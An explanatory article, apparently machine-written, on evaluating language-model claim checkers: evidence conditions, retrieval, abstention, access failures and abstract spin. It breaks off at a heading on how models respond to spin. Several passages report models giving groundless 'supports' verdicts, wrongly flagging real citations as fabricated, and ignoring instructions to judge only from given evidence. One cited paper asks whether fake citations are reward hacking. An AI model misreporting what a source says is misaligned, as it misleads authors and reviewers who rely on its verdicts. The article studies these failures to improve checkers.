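# Testing language-model claim checkers when the source text is missing: abstracts, snippets, full papers and when to abstain

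## What a claim checker decides and what it gets to read

A claim checker is a language model, alone or in a pipeline with other software, that reads evidence and decides whether it supports a claim, contradicts it, or contains too little to settle it. The evidence is usually a paper that the claim's author cited or pages that a search returned. The verdict describes how the claim relates to the evidence, not whether the claim is true. A checker can correctly find that a flawed paper supports a false claim, or that a cited paper never addresses a true one.

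Authors use claim checkers on their own reference lists. *CiteLLM* (2026) describes a tool that confirms that a paper exists and is accessible, then compares its text with the sentence that would cite it. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes one built for peer reviewers, who rarely have time to open the references. Database curators who link each entry to a publication, professional fact-checkers, and people who read reports written by AI research assistants also need to check claims against sources. Bad references are common. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) cites a study in which 11% to 41% of references, depending on the field, lacked the information needed to support the statement that cited them.

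### The three verdicts

*Supports* means the evidence gives good reason to accept the claim, and *contradicts* means it gives good reason to reject it. *Not enough information* (NEI) means the evidence shown does neither.

This scheme became standard through *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 short general-knowledge claims. Annotators wrote the claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. Annotators then checked each claim against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages, without using their own knowledge. This rule can lead to odd-looking verdicts. Given the sentence that Shakira is a Colombian singer, the recommended verdict on "Shakira is Canadian" is NEI, because she could hold both citizenships.

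The guidelines reserved NEI for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle. In practice, annotators worked mostly from introductions and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. They found 72% of the evidence sentences that experts found without a suggested time limit. Some claims may therefore be labeled NEI because a short search missed the evidence, but probably not many, since the dataset's creators found four wrong labels when they rechecked 227 examples.

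In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied the scheme to science with SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, mostly biomedical. Annotators turned sentences that cite a paper into short, checkable claims without seeing the cited abstract, and an expert wrote negated versions to supply contradictions. Other annotators then judged each claim only against a given abstract, because deciding whether the claim is true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

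Abstracts were used instead of full papers partly because they are quicker to annotate and because earlier attempts to annotate whole papers had produced little agreement between annotators. Using abstracts also seemed acceptable because the annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited ones. The other 37% could only be labelled NEI, even though whoever wrote the original sentence had presumably found something in the paper worth citing.

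FEVER and SciFact no longer serve as measures of skill, but newer projects still follow their conventions. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) uses FEVER's three verdicts in a new benchmark, and the 2026 edition of ClimateCheck, a shared task on climate claims, still has systems retrieve and judge abstracts. Some projects add a verdict. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims used in a competition (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*), has a fourth label for conflicting evidence, and RefVerifier has a label for partial support.

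An extra label such as "partially supported" can change a checker's score substantially, so a published accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers mapped the labels. Mocan and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra on SciFact claims with the relevant evidence supplied. It was right 91% of the time when "partially supported" counted as support, and 65% of the time when the same answers counted as NEI.

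### One claim, six things to read

The *evidence condition* is what the checker gets to read before it answers. The table varies this condition, from no evidence to the complete trial report, for an invented claim about an invented drug: "In the cited trial, patients over 65 had fewer migraine days on zelmorin than on placebo."

| Evidence condition | What the checker finds there | Correct verdict on that text |
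|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed book) | Only the claim itself | NEI |
| Title | "Zelmorin for the prevention of migraine: a randomised trial" | NEI |
| Abstract | Adults aged 18 to 80 had 2.1 fewer migraine days a month on zelmorin than on placebo | NEI |
| Snippet | "… patients over 65 had fewer migraine days on zelmorin than on placebo …" | Supports |
| Retrieved passages | The whole sentence, which begins "In an earlier pilot study", and a paragraph on how the trial grouped patients by age | NEI |
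| Full text | A results table: patients over 65 had 6.1 migraine days a month on zelmorin and 5.3 on placebo | Contradicts |

In the closed-book condition, the checker can use only *parametric knowledge*, which is what a model remembers from training. This is enough for some claims. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) give the example "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", to which a model should assign a probability of truth close to 1 without looking anything up. They treat checking without retrieval as a separate task, in which the model judges whether a claim is correct rather than whether a given text supports it.

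The two tasks call for different instructions. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) presents both, one telling the model to verify the claim strictly against the provided evidence and the other telling it to use general knowledge. Problems arise when a model given the first instruction answers from general knowledge anyway. A model trained on text about many migraine drugs may well answer "supports" to the zelmorin claim without being given any evidence. Even if that answer were correct, the user would learn nothing about the trial from it.

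The title states what the investigators tested but not what they found. The abstract comes closer to supporting the claim, because it reports an average benefit for people aged 18 to 80. But those over 65 could have done worse than the average, so the careful verdict is still NEI. That verdict is wrong for the full paper, so the test's designers have to decide in advance whether to score against the correct label for the abstract or for the paper.

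A *snippet* is the few lines of a page that a search engine displays in its results. The snippet in this example supports the claim but is misleading, because the cut removed the words that attribute the finding to another study. The example is contrived, but the risk is common. Deng and colleagues point out that the introductions of scientific papers often cite earlier work that conflicts with the paper's own conclusions. Models also often stop at snippets. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), seven search-equipped model configurations received the same search results, and the share of tasks they answered without opening any page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%.

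### How a pipeline chooses passages

*Retrieval* means searching a document or a large collection for the parts that bear on a claim. A typical pipeline first cuts the document into passages. RefVerifier's retriever uses overlapping windows of three sentences, so a finding that crosses the edge of one window still appears whole in another. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger passages of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

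The pipeline then scores every passage against the claim. Keyword scoring, for which the usual method has the name BM25, rewards shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Meaning-based scoring converts claim and passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and measures the distance. Many systems blend the two. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, rank each sentence by

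R = αS + (1 − α)B,

where S is the meaning-based score, B the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α the weight on meaning. They settled on α = 0.9. Finally the pipeline hands the top few passages to the model and discards the rest: five sentences in their system, three windows in RefVerifier's retriever, two of the large pieces in DeepSciVerify.

How often the checker receives the right passage depends heavily on the document's length. On 166 SciFact claims, where the source is only an abstract, Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues found that an evidence sentence ranked first for 56% of claims and in the top five for 94%. Finding the passage is harder in full papers. In RefVerifier's test on biomedical papers, ranking by meaning alone put an annotated passage in the top three for 52% of the citing sentences. Adding a second, slower model to reorder the best candidates raised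 this to 69%, so the checker still didn't receive an annotated passage in nearly a third of cases.

Ranking passages by their resemblance to a claim can miss evidence when the claim depends on several facts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Verifying it takes three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. "France" is the only content word the last passage shares with the claim, so a single search may well miss it.

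Successful retrieval does not guarantee a correct verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their checker, built on one open-weights model with 9 billion parameters, had marked NEI even though the evidence settled them. In 33 of these cases, the model had the complete evidence. It abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it gave a definite answer, but an automatic rule meant to catch unsupported verdicts overrode it. A reader who sees only the NEI label cannot tell these 33 errors from failed searches.

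### Accuracy, calibration and abstention

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. *Calibration* is how closely a checker's stated confidence matches how often its verdicts are right. If a well-calibrated checker gives a hundred verdicts at 90% confidence, about ninety of them are correct. *Abstention* means withholding a supporting or contradicting verdict because the evidence is too weak or the checker's confidence is too low.

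Suppose a checker is given ten claims, and the evidence supports four, contradicts two and leaves four open. The checker never answers "not enough information" (NEI). It gets the six settled claims right, calls the four open ones supported, and states 90% confidence every time. Its accuracy is only 60%, so it is poorly calibrated. If it stated 60% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated on these ten claims, but the user still couldn't tell which verdicts were right, because that would require lower confidence on the wrong verdicts than on the right ones.

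Now suppose the checker abstains by answering NEI on the four open claims and, out of caution, on one of the settled ones. It gives definite verdicts on the other five, all of them correct. Accuracy rises to 90%, and the only mistake is an NEI where a definite verdict was available. A checker that answered NEI to everything would also never mislead anyone, but it would be useless and score 40%.

NEI is a finding about the text, while abstention is a decision by the system, but in practice they often share one output, which hides the difference. Abstaining helps only if the signal that triggers it is related to the system's errors. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues tested a system that gave a verdict only when a language model and a smaller, specialised classifier agreed, and otherwise returned NEI. They expected fewer mistakes, but with the best of their three language models, Qwen3 8B,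 the score averaged over the three verdicts (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.79 to 0.74, in many cases because disagreement from the weaker classifier had turned a correct answer into NEI.

A good test score can hide a dangerous tool. The first checker in the ten-claim example would score 100% on a test made up only of the six settled claims. Real models show a milder form of this problem. Sadeghi and colleagues tested several on SCitance, a dataset that pairs citing sentences with abstracts. When the test contained only supported and contradicted claims, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right verdict 93% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 88%. When the test also included open claims and allowed NEI as a verdict, they fell to 81% and 74%. The full test set has only 91 claims, so a single claim changes a score by about one percentage point, but the scores of all four models in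 the comparison fell.

In a larger sample of 565 claims from the same dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 90% of the contradictions but only 56% of the claims that the abstract left open. It called 34% of those open claims supported. At that rate, a user who submits 100 open claims gets 44 definite verdicts that have no basis in the text. GPT-5.4 erred in the other direction and marked a third of the supported claims NEI. Both models now have successors, which may strike a different balance. The weakness also appears outside scientific abstracts. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

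A groundless "supports" is a worse mistake than a needless NEI. Someone who gets an NEI will go and read the paper, but a "supports" is a reason to skip it, and the reference then stays in the manuscript or the database entry.

### Why partial evidence is common

Open claims matter mainly because checkers often don't have the whole source. Many papers are behind paywalls, while their abstracts are free. RefVerifier tries many open repositories in turn, but it obtained the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references.

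Web pages present other obstacles. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up test pages with hidden codes at known positions, asked commercial AI search services about them and compared the answers with the researchers' own server logs. Anthropic's fetcher follows robots.txt, a file in which publishers can list what automated visitors may read, so a publisher can block it. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers do not honour the file. No service read content that appears only after a page runs JavaScript, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. Services also stored failures, so a page that had once returned an error could stay out of answers after its owner had fixed it.

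The user sees little of this. When xAI's service cuts a long page short, it gives no notice, and the answer looks the same as one based on the whole page.

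## Telling a silent source from an unread one

A claim checker could mark the migraine claim "unverifiable" for several reasons. It may have read the whole trial report and found no results by age. The publisher's server may have refused the request, so the checker read nothing. Or the checker may have read the report, found a results table whose column headings disappeared when software converted the PDF to text, and reached a different verdict each time it ran.

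If the paper doesn't address the claim, the author needs another source or has to change the sentence. If the checker never read the paper, the citation is still unchecked, and someone has to get the text. If the checker read the paper but can't reach a verdict, a person should look at the passages it found. The user can't tell from the word "unverifiable" which of these to do.

Many systems are designed to give the same verdict whether the source doesn't settle the claim or the system never read it. DeepSciVerify, a pipeline by Sadeghi and colleagues, reads the abstract first and looks for the full paper only if the abstract leaves the claim open. It gives only the usual three verdicts, so a user who gets "not enough information" (NEI) can't tell whether the system searched the full paper and found no answer or never obtained it.

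### Three fields instead of one label

A small change to the output fixes this. The checker reports three things separately:

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| `verdict` | supports, contradicts, NEI, or empty |
| `text_read` | none, title, abstract, snippet, passages, full text |
| `access_failure` | none, not found, refused, incomplete, not tried |

The verdict stays empty if the checker read nothing or couldn't decide. When testing a model, it makes sense to count NEI as the correct answer to an empty page, as in the migraine table, but in a working tool that answer would mislead users, who take NEI as a statement about the paper.

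The combinations then point to different next steps:

| What happened | `verdict` | `text_read` | `access_failure` | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole paper does not address the claim | NEI | full text | none | Change the citation or the claim |
| The abstract leaves the claim open and the paper is behind a paywall | NEI | abstract | refused | Get the paper another way |
| The server refused every request | empty | none | refused | Try other copies, then ask someone with access |
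| A database lookup found no matching record | empty | none | not found | Search elsewhere before doubting the citation |
| The model read the paper but cannot settle on a verdict | empty | full text | none | Show a person the relevant passages |

How unsure a model has to be before it leaves the verdict empty depends on its calibration. The other two fields involve no judgment. The software that fetches pages has the server's reply and the length of the text it received, so the software should fill in both fields, not the language model.

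### How often the text is available

Sadeghi and colleagues tried to retrieve all 412 papers cited in SCitance. They obtained 391 abstracts (94.9%) and 333 full texts (80.8%). They had only the abstract for 74 papers and nothing for five. The 21 abstracts they failed to retrieve do exist, since the dataset includes them.

Another project did much worse at obtaining full papers. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, describe a system that uses Anthropic's Claude models to summarise what each human gene does. It normally reads only abstracts. In a side test on 100 genes, they tried to give it whole papers but obtained only about 46% of those cited, which they blame on paywalls.

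Much of the gap probably comes from how hard each team looked. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman used PubMed Central, Europe PMC and Unpaywall, which index or host free copies. Sadeghi and colleagues tried the link in the citation, the preprint server arXiv, Semantic Scholar and PubMed Central. If all of those failed, they had a language model search the web for a free copy, including in university repositories. They instructed the model to report failure rather than guess an address.

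The papers differed too. About half of the 100 genes were chosen because they were hard cases for the system, while the SCitance papers come from an established research dataset. Nobody has run both retrieval methods on the same papers, so the effect of each difference is unknown. RefVerifier's 57.6% lies between the two rates. None of these figures is likely to carry over to other references, so anyone planning to rely on a checker should measure the rate on their own.

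These rates also cover only papers that somebody knew to look for. Affinage finds its literature mainly by searching titles for the gene's name, so it may miss a key paper that names the gene only in its text. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman point out that such a miss goes undetected, because their later checks cover only the papers the search returned.

When the model finds no evidence about a gene, the software searches again under the name of the protein the gene encodes, if that name is distinctive. The model reads the new results before the system concludes that the evidence is missing. A claim checker could similarly search for an alternative title or a preprint version. This remedy is partial because the second search starts only when the first reading finds nothing, so it can't catch a case where the first search returned some papers but missed the important one.

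### Refusals that leave little trace

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) gives a rare count of how often works are labelled "unverifiable" because access is blocked. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weights models and checked whether each work they cited exists, which is easier than checking whether it supports a claim. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any answers.

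A language model that could search the web and open pages rechecked 6,852 citations that bibliographic databases had already matched to a real work. It called 4,828 real, 1,836 fabricated and 188 (2.74%) unverifiable. In 45 of those 188 cases (23.9%), the model's written reasoning mentioned refused access, such as a server rejecting the request, a cookie wall or a page that wouldn't load.

Naboulsi calls the 23.9% a lower bound because it comes from a keyword search of that reasoning. If the model hit a paywall and wrote only that it found no confirmation, the search missed the case. A log from the fetching software would have given the true figure.

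The 2.74% also applies only to citations that had already matched a database record, which made most of them easy to trace. Among the 31,980 citations that the databases had not confirmed, the unverifiable share ranged from 7% to 17% across different parts of the run.

The share of unverifiable citations also varied by field, from 3.63% for medical citations to 2.15% for academic ones. Access was refused in 27 of the 101 medical cases and 12 of the 75 academic ones. Naboulsi attributes the difference to publishers' access policies. A reader who treats "unverifiable" as a sign of a bad citation would wrongly conclude that the models were less careful about medicine.

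Unread sources can distort a study's results even if nobody mislabels them. Naboulsi left out any answer whose citations were all unverifiable. That removed 3.9% of the legal answers that contained citations, but only 0.1% of the medical ones and 0.03% of the academic ones. The direction of the bias is unknown because an unreachable citation may be a real work behind a paywall or an invention. Naboulsi repeated the analysis with every unverifiable citation counted as fabricated, and the main conclusions held. Anyone who publishes a test of a claim checker can do the same with little extra work.

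How undecided entries are counted can greatly change a tool's score. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for errors in reference lists, including a rule-based one of their own that left 14% of the entries undecided. Based on the same output, the tool caught 82% of the bad references when they counted undecided entries as valid and 99% when they left those entries out.

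### From "not found" to "false"

A checker that finds no record of a source may conclude that the citation is fake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often this happens in law. Its benchmark, published in June 2026, consists mostly of excerpts from briefs filed in US appeals courts before 2022, with errors planted in some of the citations. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

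The test set included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, flagged 10.9%. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but the spread shows that this error rate depends heavily on the model and the software around it.

A lookup that returns nothing doesn't prove that somebody made the case up. The lookup can miss a case that the database holds, and the database can lack a case that exists. Even if the case doesn't exist, it doesn't follow that somebody invented it.

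A lookup can fail even when the database holds the case. One brief cited pages 608–09 of a Supreme Court decision. GPT-5 looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the decision begins on page 599. A second lookup, using page 599, found it. Many of the other missing citations used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, two commercial services. CourtListener may hold those opinions without those numbers.

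A real case may also be missing from the database. Of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from their briefs, 2,854 (about 10%) had no match in CourtListener. They also asked GPT-5.1 to write legal documents, and 6.57% of its citations were hallucinated. At those rates, 1,000 citations would include about 66 fabricated ones and 934 real ones, and the lookup would miss about 95 of the real ones. Even if it also missed every fabricated one, only 66 of the 161 missing citations, or 41%, would be fabricated. A failed lookup makes fabrication much more likely, but a checker that flagged every missing citation as fabricated would be wrong more often than right.

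A citation can also be wrong without being invented. One error the models found in the original briefs was a volume number with two digits swapped, 624 for 642. A lawyer should correct that, but it doesn't justify accusing anyone of making up a case.

The better systems kept searching when CourtListener had no match for a citation. In one such case, a brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision, by its Westlaw number. GPT-5 searched the web and found a document from another federal court that cited the same case under the same number. It rightly accepted the citation as genuine, even though a Google Scholar search found nothing. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the missing citations through other sources and left 33 pending.

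However, confirming that a case exists doesn't show what it decided. If the brief had relied on *Walters* for a particular rule of law, the checker should still have left the verdict empty and recorded that it had read no text.

The benchmark also shows why `access_failure` needs the values "incomplete" and "not tried". Of the opinions the models retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, so a model could retrieve an opinion and still be unable to check a page reference. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes before it had checked every citation.

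More searching doesn't fix the error by itself. In tests from May 2026, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 working from memory wrongly flagged 41.1% of valid academic references. With up to five database lookups per reference, it caught more of the bad ones (97%, up from 84%) but wrongly flagged 47.8% of the valid ones. They attribute the rise in wrong flags to the model's tendency to flag a reference as soon as one lookup finds no match, so each extra lookup gave it another chance to make that mistake.

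Naboulsi prevented one form of this mistake with a fixed rule. Academic indexes don't cover US court cases, so the software ignored a failure to find a case there. If CourtListener had no match either, the software recorded the citation as unverifiable, not fabricated.

### Why silence is not refutation

The same mistake can happen after a checker has read the source. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, then checked claims from a sample of the articles against Wikipedia and other reference sites.

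The checker's instructions allowed it to call a claim refuted only if the evidence included a statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence didn't address the matter, the verdict had to be "insufficient", which is equivalent to "not enough information" (NEI). For example, the claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted by a page that gives the year as 1850, but if the page mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art, the verdict is "insufficient".

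The model sometimes broke the rule anyway. As a safeguard, the software searched the explanation of every refutation for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed the verdict if it found one. This affected 2.3% of the refutations.

A checker that treats unaddressed claims as refuted reports a higher false-claim rate for the same set of claims. Suppose a checker compares 200 claims with an encyclopedia, which supports 140, contradicts 4 and doesn't address 56. The false-claim rate is 4 out of 200, or 2%. If the checker treats a quarter of the unaddressed claims as refuted, it counts 14 more as false and the rate rises to 9%. If it treats all of them that way, the rate rises to 30%.

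Where Wikipedia had an article on the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims on average, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. Counting that last group as false would have raised the false-claim rate from 1.2% to nearly 32%.

A judge that confused silence with refutation would also have made the model in the study, GPT-5 mini, appear to invent far more about obscure subjects. The model started from one article and followed links outward. Wikipedia left 4% of claims open one link away and 43% six links away, while the contradicted share never rose above 2%. The model may have invented more about obscure subjects, but Wikipedia's silence can't show that it did.

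The 1.2% is approximate. A human annotator reviewed a sample of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 82% of the "refuted" ones. Saeed and Razniewski say that people and models disagree most about whether a text contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it.

The rule doesn't separate silent sources from unread ones, though. For subjects missing from Wikipedia, the software collected up to three web pages, using the search snippet when a site blocked it. The judge left 41.8% of the claims about these subjects open. The blocked pages may well have contained enough evidence to settle some of them.

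### When silence counts as evidence

There is an exception. A source's silence counts against a claim if the source would have reported the fact had it been true. Let d be the probability that the source would mention the fact if it were true. If the fact is false, assume that the source certainly doesn't mention it. Then

odds that the claim is true after silence = odds before × (1 − d).

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If d is 0.95, silence lowers that chance to about 5%. If d is 0.1, silence lowers it only to 47%.

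Suppose a checker is testing the claim that two patients died during the zelmorin trial. If it has read the full report, and the table headed "All deaths during the trial" is empty, the correct verdict is "contradicts", because an empty table under that heading means that nobody died. If it has read only an abstract that doesn't mention deaths, the verdict is NEI, because abstracts leave out a great deal. The exception therefore applies only if the checker has read the part of the source where the fact would appear, which is another reason to record what it read.

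Saeed and Razniewski's rule has no explicit exception for complete lists. That does little harm with Wikipedia, because encyclopedia articles aren't meant to list every fact about their subjects. A checker that reads trial reports or official registers needs the exception, and its instructions should name the kinds of list it may treat as complete.

The same reasoning applies to databases. Liu and colleagues contrast CourtListener with CanLII, a free Canadian database whose coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. One Canadian decision they cite treats "a simple search on CanLII" as enough to establish whether a case exists. That's reasonable for a recent Canadian case, but a failed search of CourtListener is much weaker evidence that a case doesn't exist.

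Developers can estimate d by searching for things they know exist and counting how many the search finds. Naboulsi did something similar when writing questions that had no correct citation, which required checking that no matching work existed. The software searched four databases for each invented title, allowing for small spelling differences, and discarded the question if anything partly matched. Another filter looked for works with a similar meaning, and it caught all 30 pairs in a test on papers known to be near-duplicates.

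At the other extreme, a model's memory contains nothing about papers published after its training data ends, so d is zero for those papers and failing to recognise one is no evidence. Kim and colleagues found that most of the models they tested still flagged such papers too often.

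## What an abstract leaves out or overstates

An abstract can omit a finding or overstate it, and the two problems affect a claim checker differently. When a finding is missing, like the results for patients over 65 in the zelmorin abstract, a careful checker answers "not enough information" (NEI). But if the abstract describes zelmorin as effective when the trial found no clear difference from placebo, the checker answers "supports" with high confidence. Withholding low-confidence verdicts won't prevent this error, because nothing in the abstract gives the checker a reason to be unsure.

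### Findings that appear only in the body

CIViC is a free public database of what published papers show about mutations in cancer, for example that tumours with a certain mutation respond to a certain drug. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) turned part of it into a test set, CIViC-Fact, in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*. They report that 61% of the database's clinically relevant claims depend on experimental results or tables that the abstract doesn't contain.

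They give the 61% figure without explaining how they counted. Their test set has a similar split, with 3,160 claims (62%) that come with evidence from the full text and 1,937 (38%) with evidence from the abstract, although these totals include claims that the team altered or generated to imitate errors. Papers also repeat material from the abstract in the body, so an expert may sometimes have marked a passage in the body when the abstract would have been enough. The true share of claims that need the full text could therefore be somewhat below 61%.

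How often an abstract is enough also depends on the claims. Abstracts were enough much more often for SciFact, whose annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts. CIViC's claims are unusually specific. They name a gene variant, a disease and often a drug, and small differences matter. Reviewers faulted one entry for giving the disease as breast cancer when the case report concerned breast ductal carcinoma. A checker couldn't have found that mistake from an abstract that mentioned only breast cancer.

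### The ceiling on an abstract-only score

Of 100 claims like CIViC's that the full paper either supports or contradicts, the abstract settles at most 39. A checker that reads only the abstract and never goes beyond it will therefore answer "not enough information" (NEI) to at least 61. If the testers score it against the full paper, all those answers count as errors, even though each is correct for the abstract.

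Suppose a checker that reads only abstracts got 70 of the 100 claims right in a published test. The abstract settles only 39 of the claims, so at least 31 of the correct verdicts had no basis in what the checker read. If it got only 35 of those 39 right, that number rises to 35, half of its correct verdicts.

Such verdicts can come from what the model learned in training or from guessing, and guessing works well on a database that is mostly accurate. When Reisle and colleagues reviewed 90 random CIViC entries, only 7 needed revision. A checker that approved all 90 without reading anything would have been right about 83, or 92%. A checker that reads only abstracts can therefore score well against the full papers even when the abstracts don't contain enough evidence.

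The maximum score for a checker that sees only the abstract is higher if the test includes claims that the full paper leaves open, because the checker can get those right by answering "not enough information" (NEI). Testers can find the maximum for their own claims by having people mark which ones the abstract settles.

### Which findings authors leave out

Authors are much more likely to leave a result out of the abstract if it shows no effect. Milan, Woolley and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of P Values in the Abstract Compared With the Main Text*, counted the statistical results in 61 trials of a cell therapy for knee arthritis. The main texts contained 1,041 statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce, and the abstracts contained 169, about one in six. For non-significant results, the counts were 894 and 44, about one in twenty.

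Some of this selection is reasonable, because the abstracts averaged 285 words and authors tend to give that space to the primary outcome, the result they designed the trial to measure. But it means that a checker given only the abstract will often label a claim such as "the treatment did not improve walking" as "not enough information" (NEI), even when the full paper reports exactly that.

An abstract can also omit a whole topic that the paper covers. Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019), in *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias*, searched for studies that had followed groups of people over time and reported whether diesel exhaust was linked to bladder cancer. They found 28 by reading full texts. Only 12 mentioned the bladder in the title, abstract or keywords, and three of those did so only because a database had added the keyword. A checker given only the abstracts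 of the other 16 would find nothing about bladder cancer in them, and a search of abstracts for the topic would miss those papers.

The 12 visible papers together gave a relative risk of 1.10, where 1 means no added risk, while all 28 gave 1.03. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this one case is weak evidence of bias, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if authors mention bladder cancer in the abstract mainly when they find an added risk.

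Abstracts also give little space to methods. *Do not make clinical decisions based on abstracts of healthcare research* (Nascimento, Ostelo and colleagues, 2021) combined 27 surveys that compared abstracts with reporting checklists. The abstracts fully reported between 28% and 73% of the checklist items, depending on the field. In one survey of 153 infectious-disease trials, 93% of the abstracts described the treatments, but only 12% reported whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment (blinding).

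*CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* warns that leaving out contrary results, such as side effects, could seriously mislead readers. If an abstract describes a drug's benefits but omits its harms, a checker may accept the claim that the drug is safe when the right answer is "not enough information" (NEI).

### How often abstracts disagree with their papers

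Distortion is harder to count because researchers define it differently. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) collected 17 biomedical studies, which found inconsistencies in 4% to 78% of abstracts, with a median of 39%. In the studies that separately counted major inconsistencies, such as a different primary outcome, main result or conclusion, the median was 19%.

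The 39% is not the chance that an abstract will mislead a checker. Eleven of the 17 studies compared conference abstracts with papers that came out later, often after the authors had enrolled more patients. Only six compared an abstract with the paper it belongs to, and they counted very different things:

| Papers compared | What the researchers counted | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 in psychology | Information that conflicts with the paper or doesn't appear in it | 13% |
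| 126 on diagnostic tests | Only the best results, or stronger conclusions than in the paper | 23% |
| 72 trials with a non-significant primary outcome | Conclusions that make the result look favourable | 58% |
| 243 in pharmacy | Conflicting, missing or misplaced information, and breaches of the journal's instructions | 61% |
| 264 in six general medical journals | Data that conflict with the paper or don't appear in it | 18% to 68%, depending on the journal |
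| 40 on lumbar spine surgery | Conflicting or missing data, or important negative results left out | 75% |

Many of these faults wouldn't change a checker's verdict. A wrong patient count affects only claims about the number of patients, and a breach of the journal's instructions doesn't affect any claim. The spine surgery figure also combines distortions with omissions.

*Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* compares the abstract conclusions of 60 psychiatry trials with the primary outcomes in the full texts, and finds overstatements in 20. In 44 of the abstracts, the authors concluded that the treatment was better than the control. The full texts showed a significant difference on every primary outcome in only 29 of those 44 trials. Results were mixed in seven, and no primary outcome differed significantly in four.

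A checker that relied on the conclusions would have answered "supports" 44 times, and at least 11 of those verdicts would have gone beyond the primary results. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't have helped much, because an overstated conclusion can read like a sound one.

### Spin

Researchers call reporting *spin* when it makes results look more favourable than they are, whether or not the authors intend it. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three main types: misleading reporting, such as leaving out an outcome that failed; conclusions that the statistics don't justify; and extending the result to patients the trial didn't study. It cites earlier audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts for trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

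Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found a lower rate more recently in *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?*, with spin in 26% of the abstracts of 119 trials with a non-significant primary outcome. All the trials came from highly ranked journals that publish infographics, so the sample may be better than average.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, give an example from a breast cancer trial that compared two drugs, A and B. The primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression, was 0.92, slightly in favour of A, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data were compatible with A being better or worse. The abstract's conclusion was that A was "at least as effective as" B, with results slightly favouring A. In a version without spin, the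 conclusion is that A was "not more effective".

A checker can catch this case from the abstract alone, because the abstract includes the hazard ratio, which doesn't support a claim that A delays progression longer than B. An abstract is more misleading if the authors leave out the primary result and report only a secondary outcome that went well, because then the checker has no primary result to compare with the conclusion.

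Fetching the full paper doesn't remove spin. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on the subject. Among trials that had tried and failed to show that one treatment was better, the median prevalence of spin was 60.5% in abstracts and 60.3% in main texts. Muller and colleagues found a rate of 26% in both. The full paper helps because it normally includes the detailed results, so a checker that reads only the discussion and conclusions gains little.

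### How models respond to spin

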